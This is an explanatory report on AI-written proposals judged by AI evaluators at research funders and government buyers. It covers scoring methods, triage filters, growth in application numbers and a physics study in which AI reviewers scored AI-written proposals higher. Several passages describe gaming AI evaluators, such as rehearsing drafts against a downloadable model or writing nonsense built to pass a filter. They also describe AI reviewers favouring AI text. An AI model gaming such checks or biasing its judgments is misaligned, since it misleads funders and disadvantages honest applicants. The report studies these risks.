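# AI-written proposals assessed by AI: how such decision chains work, fail and are gamed

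## What does it mean for AI to both write and judge a proposal?

A proposal is a document that asks an organisation to commit money, work or approval. Researchers send grant applications to funders, companies send bids to government buyers, and managers send business cases to their own boards. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many people have used large language models, programs that produce text by predicting which words come next, to write proposals. Some organisations that receive proposals now use these models to check, summarise, score or rank them. A language model that does any of this is an AI evaluator. When both sides use language models, a proposal can go from first draft to rejection with people reading very little of it.

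Organisations ask for proposals because they have to choose between projects that do not exist yet. A funder cannot inspect the result of an experiment before paying for it, so it guesses from a description. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, describe this guess as partly an estimate of the project's chance of success and partly an estimate of what success would be worth. Nobody has a correct score to check the guess against, and later results do not provide one, since a sensible vaccine project can fail because of side effects that no reviewer could have foreseen. Funders therefore treat the average opinion of several experts as the nearest thing to a correct score, although the experts often disagree. Because funders judge the project by its description, anything that improves only the description makes it a less reliable guide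 to the project.

### One application, from call to decision

For example, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, publishes a call for applications with its questions and its rubric, the written criteria and scale that reviewers will use. Applicants answer under headings such as vision, approach, team, ethics and costs. An AI model can draft any of these answers. Most funders allow this as long as applicants vouch for the accuracy of the result, according to DORA, a research-assessment initiative that gathered more than 40 funders' representatives in March 2026.

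Staff then check whether the applicant is eligible and the form is complete. Software handles much of this easily. Staff also have to find reviewers, and *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) lists funders in China, Russia, Canada and Norway that use automated matching to do this. Some funders add triage, a first sorting that decides which proposals get a full assessment. UKRI is testing a version run by its own staff, one of eight measures it is introducing from October 2026. Another is a retrospective trial that compares AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made.

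Reviewers then give each proposal a whole-number score from 1 to 6, with comments, and proposals with low averages go no further. Panel members read the rest alongside the reviews and assign their own preliminary scores from 0 to 10. They then meet, agree a final score for each application and rank the applications without knowing where the funding cutoff will fall. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*, an announcement from an Open University institute, lists the roles for AI that one UKRI-funded project set out to test in these stages: triage, a third reviewer, a "meta-reviewer" that merges the human opinions, and separate agents for single criteria such as originality.

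The last step is feedback, which a model can also produce. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, has built charts that show which sections of a proposal raised or lowered its predicted score. It intends them eventually for applicants as well as reviewers. An applicant could then use such a chart to revise the next draft.

### Who writes and who reads

Existing procedures assume that people write proposals and other people judge them. When funders let applicants use AI but forbid it to reviewers, people judge AI-written text. In other cases, a person writes the proposal without AI and an AI evaluator reads it first, or AI both writes and judges the proposal.

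*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) covers all four pairings of human or AI writer with human or AI reviewer, using eight research projects. Human reviewers scored both kinds of proposal at about 3.5, while AI reviewers scored the AI-written ones roughly a point higher than the human-written ones. Most real documents fall between fully human-written and fully AI-written. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares 36 proposals by people working with AI against 34 by people working with other people. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, gave the AI-assisted group a higher average score (3.94 against 3.76), while human judges scored the two groups almost the same (3.45 and 3.41).

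When AI both writes and judges proposals, applicants can rehearse the assessment. Thelwall and colleagues built their evaluator from criteria on UKRI's public website and Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download. An applicant could assemble something very close to it, then score and revise a draft fifty times in an evening, which would be impossible with a human panel. The funder may run a different model, but rehearsing takes so little effort that even a rough match is worth having.

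The model that writes a proposal and the model that judges it may also share habits, because developers train language models on heavily overlapping text. James Wilsdon and Geraint Rees argued at a June 2026 seminar, described in the Research on Research Institute's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*, that AI writing improves the weakest proposals but not the best, so reviewers find it harder to tell them apart. They also argued that AI reviewers trained on the same data as AI writers would end up measuring simulation instead of human ideas. They presented this as a near-future risk, and the measurements so far bear on only parts of it.

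### How much the organisation hands over

"Using AI to evaluate proposals" covers tasks with very different stakes. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection*, which covers how US agencies evaluate bids and choose contractors, distinguishes software that applies fixed rules, such as a page-count check, from generative systems that suggest a proposal's strengths and weaknesses. Agencies will find the second kind much harder to defend when a losing bidder protests.

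Compliance checks are the simplest kind of AI assessment. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Portugal, where citizens filed about 80,000 applications to claim money back for energy-saving home improvements, with an average of eleven documents each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the invoices and compared them with the claim forms. The system labelled matching items "No Verification Needed" and sent mismatches to a person. The task suits a machine because each comparison has a right answer, such as whether the invoice total matches the form. *The Future of Grant Making*, by Wagh and Hanna, likewise reports that AI was most reliable on basic, objective criteria in a trial at MIT Solve, which runs funding challenges for social projects.

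Summarising gives AI a larger role in assessment. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, is piloting language models on the short "solution summaries" that applicants must submit before a full proposal. ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews* has the models organise and summarise, and leaves evaluation and decisions to human experts. Giving an advisory score is a larger role still. In a second Portuguese programme, for companies expanding abroad, the model condensed applications of more than 50 pages and also proposed preliminary scores, with reasons, for some sections. In triage, the AI evaluator influences which proposals get a full reading. Most of the funders at DORA's meetings prohibit AI in scientific triage.

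At the highest level of AI involvement, the model makes the funding decision. Thelwall and colleagues can imagine this in exceptional cases: emergency funding, grants too small to justify the cost of expert reviewers' time, or competitions that would otherwise be decided by lottery.

The formal grade can badly understate the AI's influence, because an official who reads an AI summary is judging the summary rather than the full proposal. George Mason University describes a hypothetical purchase of cybersecurity services with twenty bids of several hundred pages each. A losing bidder protests that the AI summary left out technical advantages buried deep in its bid, even though officials had kept full responsibility for the ratings. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured something similar in summaries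 of product reviews and news interviews. About one summary in five changed the tone of the source, for example from negative to neutral, and about one in twenty gave noticeably more weight to its opening. The models tested were small or old, and current ones may well do better.

The Portuguese business programme provides some evidence of how reviewers use such text. Before they had the tool, their own summaries of 50 applications scored 0.77 for similarity to the model's, where 1 means a near-perfect match. With the tool, their summaries of 11 applications scored 0.99. Marques and colleagues interpret this as better alignment and more standard evaluations. The same increase would also appear if reviewers passed the machine's text along almost unchanged, whether because it was good or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

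In 2022 the "la Caixa" Foundation ran a triage filter in parallel with its ordinary competition, without acting on the results. The filter flagged 116 of 546 proposals for removal. Two experienced reviewers checked the flagged proposals, and a reasonable doubt from either was enough to put one back. They put back 30. They also confirmed the removal of one proposal that won funding in the real competition, where its reviews were mixed. The following year the filter went live and flagged 98 of 493 proposals, and the reviewers confirmed 63 removals. No panel saw those 63, so nobody knows how many would have won. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect later versions of the filter to treat discarded proposals as examples of weak ones, so a wrongly removed proposal could become training material for the next round.

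### From rubric to score

Thelwall and colleagues print their short instructions in full. In one block, they tell the model that it is an expert academic reviewer and list UKRI's criteria, such as whether the work is timely and whether the plan identifies risks to delivery. In another, they give the scale from 1 ("Poor") to 6 ("Exceptional"), ask for a written assessment followed by a score, and end with the proposal.

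The model then calculates how probable each possible next word is, given all the text so far, selects one, adds it and repeats. It produces the score in the same way as the prose before it, with no separate measurement. If "4" and "5" are both fairly probable, one run may print 4 and the next 5. This variation carries some information. Four runs of 4 and one of 5 average 4.2, which hints that the proposal is slightly better than a 4. Thelwall and colleagues therefore worded the request five ways, paired each with a long and a short version of the criteria, and averaged the ten scores.

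Other designs read the probabilities directly. In one method from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model faces a single criterion at a time, and the software compares how probable "Yes" and "No" are as the next word:

Δ = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−Δ), turns that margin, Δ, into a number between 0 and 1. If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, then Δ is about 1.1 and the criterion scores 0.75. The total combines the criterion scores using the rubric's weights.

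The filter at "la Caixa" uses three smaller language models instead of a rubric. Its developers trained the models on the full text of past proposals and the scores reviewers gave them. Each model sorts a new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class by its statistical resemblance to the old ones, and the system flags it only if all three place it in the bottom class. A proposal may be placed there just because it is unlike anything the foundation has funded before.

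Prompted scoring has weak points of its own. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, point out that a model may apply the same criterion differently when someone rewords or reorders the rubric, and that the reasons it prints need not explain the score it gave. The wording matters to a surprising degree. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a program that saw only the rubric, and never the text under judgement, still predicted AI verdicts better than chance. (Some criteria may simply be harder to meet, so this is an association and not proof that the wording drives the verdict.)

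Hong and colleagues add that the model's scale may not match the human one. In one UKRI funding call, the human reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.82, while Gemma's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. A pass mark of 4 would reject a good share of the proposals on the human scores but hardly any on Gemma's, which is why Thelwall and colleagues use the model's scores only to rank proposals. Hong and colleagues try to correct the scale. They turn the rubric into a fixed checklist, require evidence from the text for each verdict, and then adjust the results to fit 200 examples that people have already scored.

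### Scatter, tilt and gaming

An AI evaluator can make different kinds of error, which need different remedies. One kind is random error, where the same document gets different verdicts on different runs. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model on a set of chatbot answers gave the same judgement three times in a row in only 61.3 per cent of cases. Averaging more runs reduces random error.

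Averaging does not reduce systematic bias, because the error goes in the same direction every time. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models graded student essays. The harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, though all twelve tracked human scores about equally well. Uniform harshness doesn't change a ranking as long as one model scores everyone. Bias damages a competition when it favours some entrants over others, such as those who submit AI-written text.

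Gaming means raising a proposal's score without improving the project it describes. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues give the extreme case of a nonsensical proposal written to pass the filter. They were not very worried, because peer reviewers would reject it at the next stage. That is reasonable when experts review what passes the filter, but much less reassuring when few people read the proposals afterwards. Gaming also undermines tests of an evaluator on old proposals, because the applicants who wrote them did not know it would assess them.

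### Why organisations want these tools

Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports that funders sometimes receive 5, 25 or more than 100 proposals for every award. The load is growing: RoRI counted 57 per cent more applications across twelve funders by late 2025 than when ChatGPT appeared. The health programme at "la Caixa" receives 500 to 700 applications a year and rejects more than nine in ten. Selection occupies around 200 remote reviewers and costs the equivalent of about 3 per cent of the programme's funding. A filter that spares those reviewers the weakest entries is appealing, though many of the foundation's own evaluators doubted that the saving was worth the trouble at that scale.

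Delays also hurt applicants, and UKRI wants to cut its processing times by at least half by 2031. On the Portuguese household claims, reviewers' productivity rose by 20.1 per cent with the tool, and the work finished more than two months sooner. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8 to 20.4 per cent, which Marques and colleagues take as a sign of fewer mistakes and more consistent decisions. This was only a before-and-after comparison, so the changes may have other causes. Human review is not very consistent either. The scores of any two UKRI reviewers of the same proposals correlated at only 0.24 on average, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

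When applicants write in a second language, reviewers are more likely to consider their proposals badly written and reject them without reading closely, a risk that Carbonell Cortés and colleagues take seriously. A drafting model can remove this disadvantage for the price of a subscription. But an AI evaluator trained on past decisions could bring it back for applicants who don't use a drafting model, because it would learn from reviewers who marked down clumsy English.

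## How common are these chains, and what drives them?

AI is now commonly used to write proposals, but its use in assessing them is less established. Many organisations are testing AI evaluators, few say they rely on one, and some reviewers use chatbots without telling anyone. The evidence is also uneven. Funders have counted applications and software vendors have surveyed writers, but much of the evidence about assessment comes from official lists, tender notices and lawyers.

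### AI among applicants

James Wilsdon and Geraint Rees published the broadest count of grant applications in *Nature* in April 2026, using figures from 12 funders in Australia, Belgium, Canada, China, Spain, the UK and the European Union that covered hundreds of thousands of applications. According to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, compared with 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, the funders reported 17 per cent more applications in 2024 and 57 per cent more in 2025. The rises ranged from 14 per cent for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142 per cent for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships for early-career researchers. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) describes the 57 per cent as an average. If that average gives small and large funders equal weight, the total number of applications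 may have grown by more or less than 57 per cent.

Wilsdon thinks AI probably caused a significant part of the sharp increases, because they began soon after ChatGPT appeared. The yearly figures fit this only loosely. Applications grew by roughly 8 per cent a year in 2023 and 2024, then by about 34 per cent in 2025, which took them from 17 to 57 per cent above the 2022 level. AI could still explain the delay, since the tools kept improving and people needed time to adopt them. But much else changed in 2025, and a count of applications cannot show whether AI wrote them. Rees and Wilsdon concede that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly whether or how" AI affected the numbers.

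Some of the growth may be older than the technology. Naddaf (2025), in *Is academic research becoming too competitive?*, reports that applications to UKRI almost doubled after 2017–18, while the share that won funding fell from 36 per cent to 19 per cent in 2024–25. ChatGPT was available for little more than the last two years of that period. (Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that the number of UKRI grants halved over seven years. That is hard to square with Naddaf's figures, because twice the applications at half the success rate gives about the same number of awards. The two may be counting different kinds of grant.)

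Funding cuts may be another cause. Grant Witness, a group that tracks the cuts, estimates that the US government has terminated, frozen or disrupted nearly 5,800 grants since March 2025 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Its co-founder Scott Delaney told The Wall Street Journal (2026) that researchers have responded by submitting more applications, hoping to improve their odds. Some American researchers have also looked to Europe.

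Few of the extra Marie Curie applications seem to have come directly from the United States. The scheme received 17,058 applications in 2025, about 6,700 (nearly 65 per cent) more than the year before. Only 1,238 came from outside the EU and its associated countries, and researchers in the United States submitted nearly half of those. Even if all 600 or so of the US applications were new, they would account for less than a tenth of the rise. Europeans trying to return home from American posts are harder to identify in the figures.

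Countries also differ in ways that access to chatbots does not explain. Sweden's research council told Naddaf that applications had risen significantly over three years, but Norway's council had not seen any major change, although researchers in both countries can use the same models.

Politicians have been less cautious about blaming AI. Science|Business' *Surge in proposals coincides with rising use of generative AI tools* quotes Denmark's science minister, Christina Egelund, who blamed it for the pressure on her country's public foundations, though she called the applications "possibly AI-generated". The president of the European Innovation Council, which funds new technology companies, has named AI as one possible reason its competitions are attracting more proposals. SwissCore's *Impact of the use of LLMs in proposal writing* reports that one of them, EIC Transition, received 257 proposals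 in 2023, 413 in 2024 and 611 in 2025.

More direct evidence comes from the proposals themselves. An analysis of US federal grant proposals, covered in Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026), found that AI use had risen sharply since 2023. In a policy notice, NIH (2025) cited evidence that AI tools had enabled lead researchers to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. It responded by limiting each lead researcher to six a year. According to the same notice, relatively few applications came from people who averaged more than six a year, so very heavy users are a small group, at least at NIH.

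Companies that bid for contracts appear to have adopted AI widely, although the evidence comes from people who sell to them. John Belden of UpperEdge, which advises companies on technology deals, cites a 2026 survey by Loopio in which 79 per cent of proposal teams had used generative AI to answer requests for proposals. Loopio sells software for answering such requests, so it has a commercial reason to publish a high number. "Had used" also covers everything from correcting grammar to drafting the whole bid.

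### AI among evaluators

The US government publishes more about its own AI use than most buyers do. The Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to list their AI uses every year. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 3,611 entries for 2025, up 105 per cent from 2024, with about half of them deployed or in pilots. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, puts the growth at nearly 70 per cent, presumably because it used a different count for 2024. The list leaves out the Defense Department, where some of the clearest signs of AI in bid evaluation have appeared.

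David Timm, a lawyer who represents contractors in disputes over awards, reports in *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026) that more than 50 entries in the civilian lists involve procurement or administration and use generative AI or related language technology. Most of the entries he names have titles too vague to show whether the tool reads bids, but one from the Department of Health and Human Services is for "assisting reviews and co-drafting technical evaluation documents". A technical evaluation is the written judgement of a bid's merits, so this tool drafts part of the assessment.

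Timm found that agencies had labelled only one of the 50-odd entries "high-impact", a category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Agencies that apply the label must manage the risks and tell bidders. He argues that any tool that helps to rank bids or find their weaknesses belongs in that category. An agency could reply that a summary is not a principal basis for a decision if the official reads the whole bid and only consults the summary. Whether that holds depends on how much of the bid the official reads, which an inventory doesn't record.

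Other entries show that much of this activity is still experimental. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, built a tool called CALI to check vendors' proposals for format, forms, certifications and compliance with requirements. An archived inventory from GSA (2025) lists it as retired. GSA's newer inventory describes procurement tools that help staff write requirements, copy data between systems and research prices. Most of these tools are still in development.

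AI is also used to screen grants for reasons unrelated to merit. According to FedScoop, a branch of the health department deployed two AI tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with presidential orders against diversity programmes.

For the Defense Department, the evidence comes from announcements and tender documents. *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, published by Timm's law firm, Burr & Forman, quotes a US Special Operations Command notice telling bidders that AI might summarise their proposals, check compliance and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks, but that officials would make every final judgement. Timm knows of only a handful of such warnings, all from defence agencies. Christ (2026), in *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery*, reports that an Army office expected to fund two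 AI tools for source selection in the 2026 fiscal year. The contractor TRAX alleges that Army evaluators have already relied on AI and copied its mistake, according to Washington Technology's report on its lawsuit, *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026).

A chain can begin before anyone writes a bid. In the same Army programme, contracting staff are testing AI that prepares the documents describing what the Army wants to buy, which can cut the work from weeks to hours. The city of Tempe, Arizona, has piloted software that generates evaluation criteria as well as the description of the work. A language model could therefore help to write the rubric, the bid that answers it and the first assessment of that bid.

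Elsewhere, governments have mostly used AI for other purposes. Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement* lists 37 examples, nearly all of which classify spending, answer questions, draft documents or look for fraud. The list includes the South African treasury's algorithms for scoring suppliers, and pilots by Finland's central purchasing agency that analyse tender documents and process suppliers' requests to take part. OECD's *AI in Government* also finds that most uses aim to make the process more efficient, and that adoption of tools such as language models is still limited. Both collections gather known examples and do not sample all public buyers, so they suggest which uses are typical but can't be used to estimate a rate.

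NASCIO (2025), the association of US state chief information officers, promotes a state framework that automates the scoring of vendors' proposals. The description promises objective, transparent and defensible evaluations, but lists empirical validation among future enhancements.

Research funders are at a similar stage. UKRI has opened data on up to 2,000 proposals to researchers who want to test AI in peer review. RoRI's *AI in Funding* describes a portfolio of UKRI projects on AI as a reviewer and on AI desk rejection, in which AI rejects a proposal before any reviewer sees it. ARPA-H explains its pilot of AI summaries more explicitly than most funders do, saying that it expects a great deal of interest in the programme. The "la Caixa" Foundation's triage filter is still unusual because it has removed proposals from a live competition.

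Official lists cannot capture shadow AI, meaning staff use of tools their employer has not approved. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) warns that officials may be using chatbots to summarise bids and draft findings without disclosing it. The article gives no figures, and lawyers who advise contractors have an interest in the problem. Still, the concern is plausible. Timm cites a report from the Department of Agriculture's inspector general, an internal watchdog, which found that poor record-keeping had increased the risk of this kind of use. Private buyers disclose even less. Belden says clients increasingly use AI to read proposals, but he gives no rate.

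### A count from paper review

The most precise measurement of AI use by reviewers comes from academic publishing, where reviewers score finished papers rather than proposals. The tasks are similar enough for this to be informative, because in both, busy experts read long technical documents and return scores with written reasons. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, publishes its submissions and reviews, so outsiders can analyse both.

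For *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Bradley Emi (2025) of Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, ran the company's detectors on about 19,000 papers and 70,000 reviews from the 2026 conference. The software classed 15,899 reviews, or 21 per cent, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Authors used AI less heavily than reviewers did. The software classed 61 per cent of papers as mostly human-written and found that AI had produced more than half the text in 9 per cent. The data exclude some fully AI-generated papers that the organisers had rejected before Emi collected them.

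ICLR requires authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and holds them responsible for the output. Having a model write a whole review may breach its ethics code. So individual reviewers, not the conference, chose to automate a fifth of its reviewing, and the organisers then had to respond.

The figure's reliability depends on the detector's accuracy. In Pangram's own test on reviews from the 2022 conference, before ChatGPT existed, the detector labelled no human reviews as fully AI-generated and wrongly reported heavy AI editing in about one in 10,000. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, says that internal and external audits have put Pangram's false-positive rate, the share of human texts it wrongly flags, below 0.1 per cent. However, in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), Rees says that detectors in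 general produce huge numbers of false positives.

This disagreement has little effect on the total. Even if the detector wrongly flagged one human review in a hundred, ten times the rate in the audits, that would add only about 700 reviews to a count of nearly 16,000. A false flag matters far more to the reviewer who receives it. A harder problem is that people's writing may have changed since 2022, partly from reading so much AI text. Testing the detector on reviews from 2022 cannot reveal errors caused by that change.

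The type of document makes a large difference. NeurIPS ran the same company's software on 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The software gave 273 of them, or 28.2 per cent, the maximum score, meaning that every passage it examined appeared to contain AI-generated text, though not that AI wrote every word. About 1 per cent of the papers that ICLR accepted for 2026 got that score. The comparison is not quite fair, because the ICLR figure covers only accepted papers. But position papers, like grant applications, depend more on persuasive prose than on experimental results.

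### Both ends of the same document

None of these counts links who or what wrote a document to who or what evaluated it. ICLR's public records would make that link possible, but Emi reports the shares for papers and reviews separately.

Each paper has about four reviews, and 21 per cent of reviews were fully AI-generated. If those reviews were spread across papers at random, the chance of a paper getting at least one would be 1 − 0.79⁴, or about 61 per cent. Since 9 per cent of papers had mostly AI text, roughly 5 or 6 per cent of submissions, or about 1,000 papers, would be both largely written by AI and reviewed by it at least once. All four reviews would be AI-generated for only 0.2 per cent of the mostly AI-written papers, or three or four in the whole conference. The real numbers would be higher if AI writing and AI reviewing are concentrated in the same research fields.

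No established figure exists for how often AI both writes and judges the same grant application or contract bid. Estimating one is difficult because funders and buyers usually keep proposals and reviews confidential. Even RoRI, with data from a dozen funders, treats such chains as a future risk. Multiplying Loopio's 79 per cent by a guess about buyers would produce a worthless estimate, because the 79 per cent counts teams that have ever used AI, not bids that AI wrote.

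There is even less evidence about the business cases that managers write for their own boards, because companies seldom publish them and private firms have no equivalent of the federal inventories. Accounts of staff generating memos that their bosses then summarise with the same software are plausible but anecdotal.

### How volume feeds on itself

Rees and Wilsdon fear that rising application numbers and automated review will reinforce each other. AI makes proposals easier to write, so funders receive more of them. The number of awards stays the same, so a smaller share succeeds, and applicants respond by applying more often. The extra proposals overload reviewers, who are often applicants themselves, and funders or reviewers turn to AI to keep up.

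Reviewing applications takes a lot of work. Suppose 200 researchers each submit five applications to a funder with 200 awards. If each application gets three reviews of four hours each, the 1,000 applications need 12,000 hours of reviewing. One in five succeeds, so each researcher wins one award on average.

If AI makes writing easier and 114 more researchers apply, the number of applications rises by 57 per cent. The success rate then falls to 12.7 per cent, so a researcher must submit almost eight applications instead of five to expect one award. If every researcher does this, the number of applications rises by another 57 per cent.

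| Stage | Applications | Reviewing hours | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 12,000 | 20% |
| More researchers apply | 1,570 | 18,840 | 12.7% |
| Each applies more often | 2,465 | 29,580 | 8.1% |

The second increase gains the applicants nothing, because there are still 200 awards for 314 people and each can still expect about 0.64 of an award. But someone who stays at five applications while the others submit eight can expect only about 0.4, so each applicant has a strong reason to keep up.

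The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) records that UKRI assessed 28,866 applications for competitive funding in 2023–24. If each application received three four-hour reviews, the reviewing would take about 346,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 200 people.

A simple economic model shows why cheaper writing has such a strong effect. People keep applying as long as the chance of winning, multiplied by what an award is worth to them, exceeds the cost of writing. With A awards, n applications, a value of V per award and a writing cost of c, they stop when

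(A / n) × V = c, so n = A × V / c

If an award is worth 100 days of work and an application takes 20 days to write, 200 awards attract 1,000 applications. If AI reduces the writing to just under 13 days, the same awards attract 1,570. Applicants spend 20,000 days on writing in both cases, so all the time AI saves goes into writing more applications. Rees says that with AI agents, which can write and submit applications on their own, the work needed for one more application falls to zero. The formula then sets no upper limit on the number of applications. In practice, the number is limited because people run out of ideas, universities must approve submissions, and funders can impose limits such as NIH's.

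The least certain step in the loop is the claim that worse odds make people apply more. Worse odds can also make people give up, and the formula predicts fewer applications when there are fewer awards. Delaney's account of American researchers supports the claim, as does Naddaf's observation that researchers now rely on outside grants both to run their laboratories and to stay employed. For such researchers, an award becomes more valuable as money gets scarcer, which raises V. The totals from the 12 funders do not separate new applicants from existing ones who apply more often, so they cannot show how much this step contributes.

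Tight budgets can also lower success rates, even without extra applications. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Policy update* (2026) notes that UKRI plans to spend £3.65 billion on curiosity-driven research in 2026–27 and £3.64 billion in 2029–30. With inflation at 2 per cent a year, that is a real cut of about 6 per cent.

### From overload to automated reading

A funder that receives 1,570 applications and has only 12,000 hours of reviewing can either shorten each review from four hours to about two and a half or reject 570 applications, 36 per cent, before full review. The live filter at "la Caixa" removed only 13 per cent, so triage that cautious would not be enough. AI summaries look more attractive. If they cut each review to two hours, the 1,570 applications would need only 9,420 hours. But another 57 per cent rise would bring 2,465 applications and require 14,790 hours, again more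 than the funder has.

AI assessment may also weaken funders' incentive to limit applications. Overloaded reviewers are a reason to set limits, as NIH did, but a funder with an AI evaluator can leave its competition open to everyone and use the software to handle the growth. Wilsdon says early figures for 2026 show applications growing even faster, though he has not given a number.

Staff shortages and a need for speed can lead agencies to use AI to evaluate proposals even if the number of proposals doesn't rise. NIH lost more than 4,000 employees in just over a year, while its listed AI uses rose from 82 to 124, according to Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026). The two changes may be unrelated, and the 124 uses cover far more than grant review. GSA explicitly says that one of its procurement tools, which checks whether products fall within the scope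 of a contract, is meant to address staffing reductions, among other problems. The Army's stated motive for its contracting tools is to be able to buy supplies quickly in a war.

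## Do AI evaluators favour proposals written by AI?

The evidence so far suggests that AI evaluators favour AI-written proposals, but estimates of how much vary widely. In the experiment with eight physics projects, AI evaluators favoured AI-written text by almost one point out of five. A study of student proposals found a difference about a seventh as large. An analysis of conference papers found hardly any favouritism once it compared reviews of the same papers.

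A general preference for AI-written text would reward any applicant who uses a language model. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own text or that of its model family, so it would reward only applicants who use the funder's model or a related one.

### A blind test with physics proposals

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* started from eight research ideas, on subjects ranging from active galaxies to the debris that lasers leave on ceramics. For each idea, an expert supplied a title, a paragraph of background and a paragraph on the goal. A graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic turned these into a one-page proposal without using AI. Students from other fields of physics and astronomy gave the same material to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in mid-2025 and kept the first answer from each. This produced 32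 proposals, eight by people and 24 by AI.

The organisers tried to remove superficial clues to authorship. All 32 proposals followed the same template and formatting, had no names, and described a method in at most five steps and fewer than 300 words. ChatGPT corrected typos and grammar mistakes in the human proposals, with instructions to change as little as possible. Four human reviewers, all faculty members or senior postdocs, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each proposal and then scored it from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, two of the most capable models generally available in mid-2026, did the same.

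The human reviewers gave the human-written proposals an average score of 3.52 and the AI-written ones 3.51. Claude gave them 3.59 and 4.47, and ChatGPT 3.47 and 4.41. The models therefore scored the human-written proposals about as people did, but scored the AI-written ones at least 0.9 points higher. The human reviewers preferred the human version of five projects and the AI version of three, while the AI reviewers preferred the AI version of all eight. If either version of a project were equally likely to be preferred, the chance of the AI version being preferred all eight times would be 1 in 256.

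The gap varied by criterion. The table shows the average score of the AI-written proposals minus that of the human-written ones.

| Criterion | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | +0.08 | +1.13 | +1.21 |
| Suitability of methods | −0.26 | +0.58 | +0.75 |
| Resources and tools | +0.17 | +1.21 | +1.13 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risk | −0.07 | +0.58 | +0.67 |

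The AI reviewers were most generous about features a writer can produce without knowing the subject well, such as orderly steps and a full list of tools. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave all 16 proposals by ChatGPT and DeepSeek a perfect 5 for clarity. The gap was smaller for methods and feasibility, which depend more on whether the plan would work. Human reviewers thought the AI-written proposals had slightly worse methods than the human-written ones.

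Neither AI reviewer favoured its own company's writer. Both gave their highest scores to the proposals by ChatGPT, and Claude Opus 4.8 liked Claude's proposals least of the three AI sets. The human reviewers put ChatGPT's proposals last, at 3.25, so the models' favourite writer was the one the physicists liked least. (The reviewers were much newer than the models that wrote the proposals, so this is a test of loyalty to a company's style and not to a model's own text.)

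Asking a model who wrote a proposal might itself influence the score. To check this, the organisers had another OpenAI model, Codex 5.5 Pro, score all the proposals before they asked it about authorship. It gave the AI-written ones 4.51 and the human-written ones 3.50, so the question did not cause the gap. The model could still have detected AI writing without being asked. The two main AI reviewers correctly identified who wrote all 32 proposals. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, recognised only 67 per cent of the AI-written ones, and its gap was about half as large, 4.24 against 3.72. This is consistent with recognition leading to higher scores, but the evidence comes from only one model.

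The experiment was small, and a one-page plan leaves out most of what a real grant application contains. The four human reviewers had also co-written the paper, and they often disagreed with each other. Some of the human-written plans were thin. The one on gravitational waves averaged only 2.4 from the human reviewers, and its author had no grant at stake.

The paper also emphasises a correlation of −0.95 between the score of a project's human-written plan and the AI versions' lead over it. Much of this correlation is arithmetic, because the lead is the AI score minus the human score, so a lower human score automatically makes the lead larger. The correlation would be strong even if every AI-written proposal had received the same score.

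### Separating bias from quality

If AI-written proposals are better, an evaluator should give them higher scores. Without a correct score to check against, researchers usually take human judgement as the baseline and measure how far the AI evaluator departs from it:

excess = (AI evaluator's score for AI-written text − its score for human-written text) − (the same difference for human reviewers)

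For Claude Opus 4.8, this gives (4.47 − 3.59) − (3.51 − 3.52), or 0.89. For ChatGPT 5.5 Pro it gives 0.95.

The calculation assumes that people judge AI-written text fairly, and they may not. The human reviewers in the physics experiment correctly identified 79 per cent of the AI-written proposals before scoring them. If they marked down proposals that looked AI-written, the AI-written proposals deserved more than 3.5, and part of the excess comes from human prejudice.

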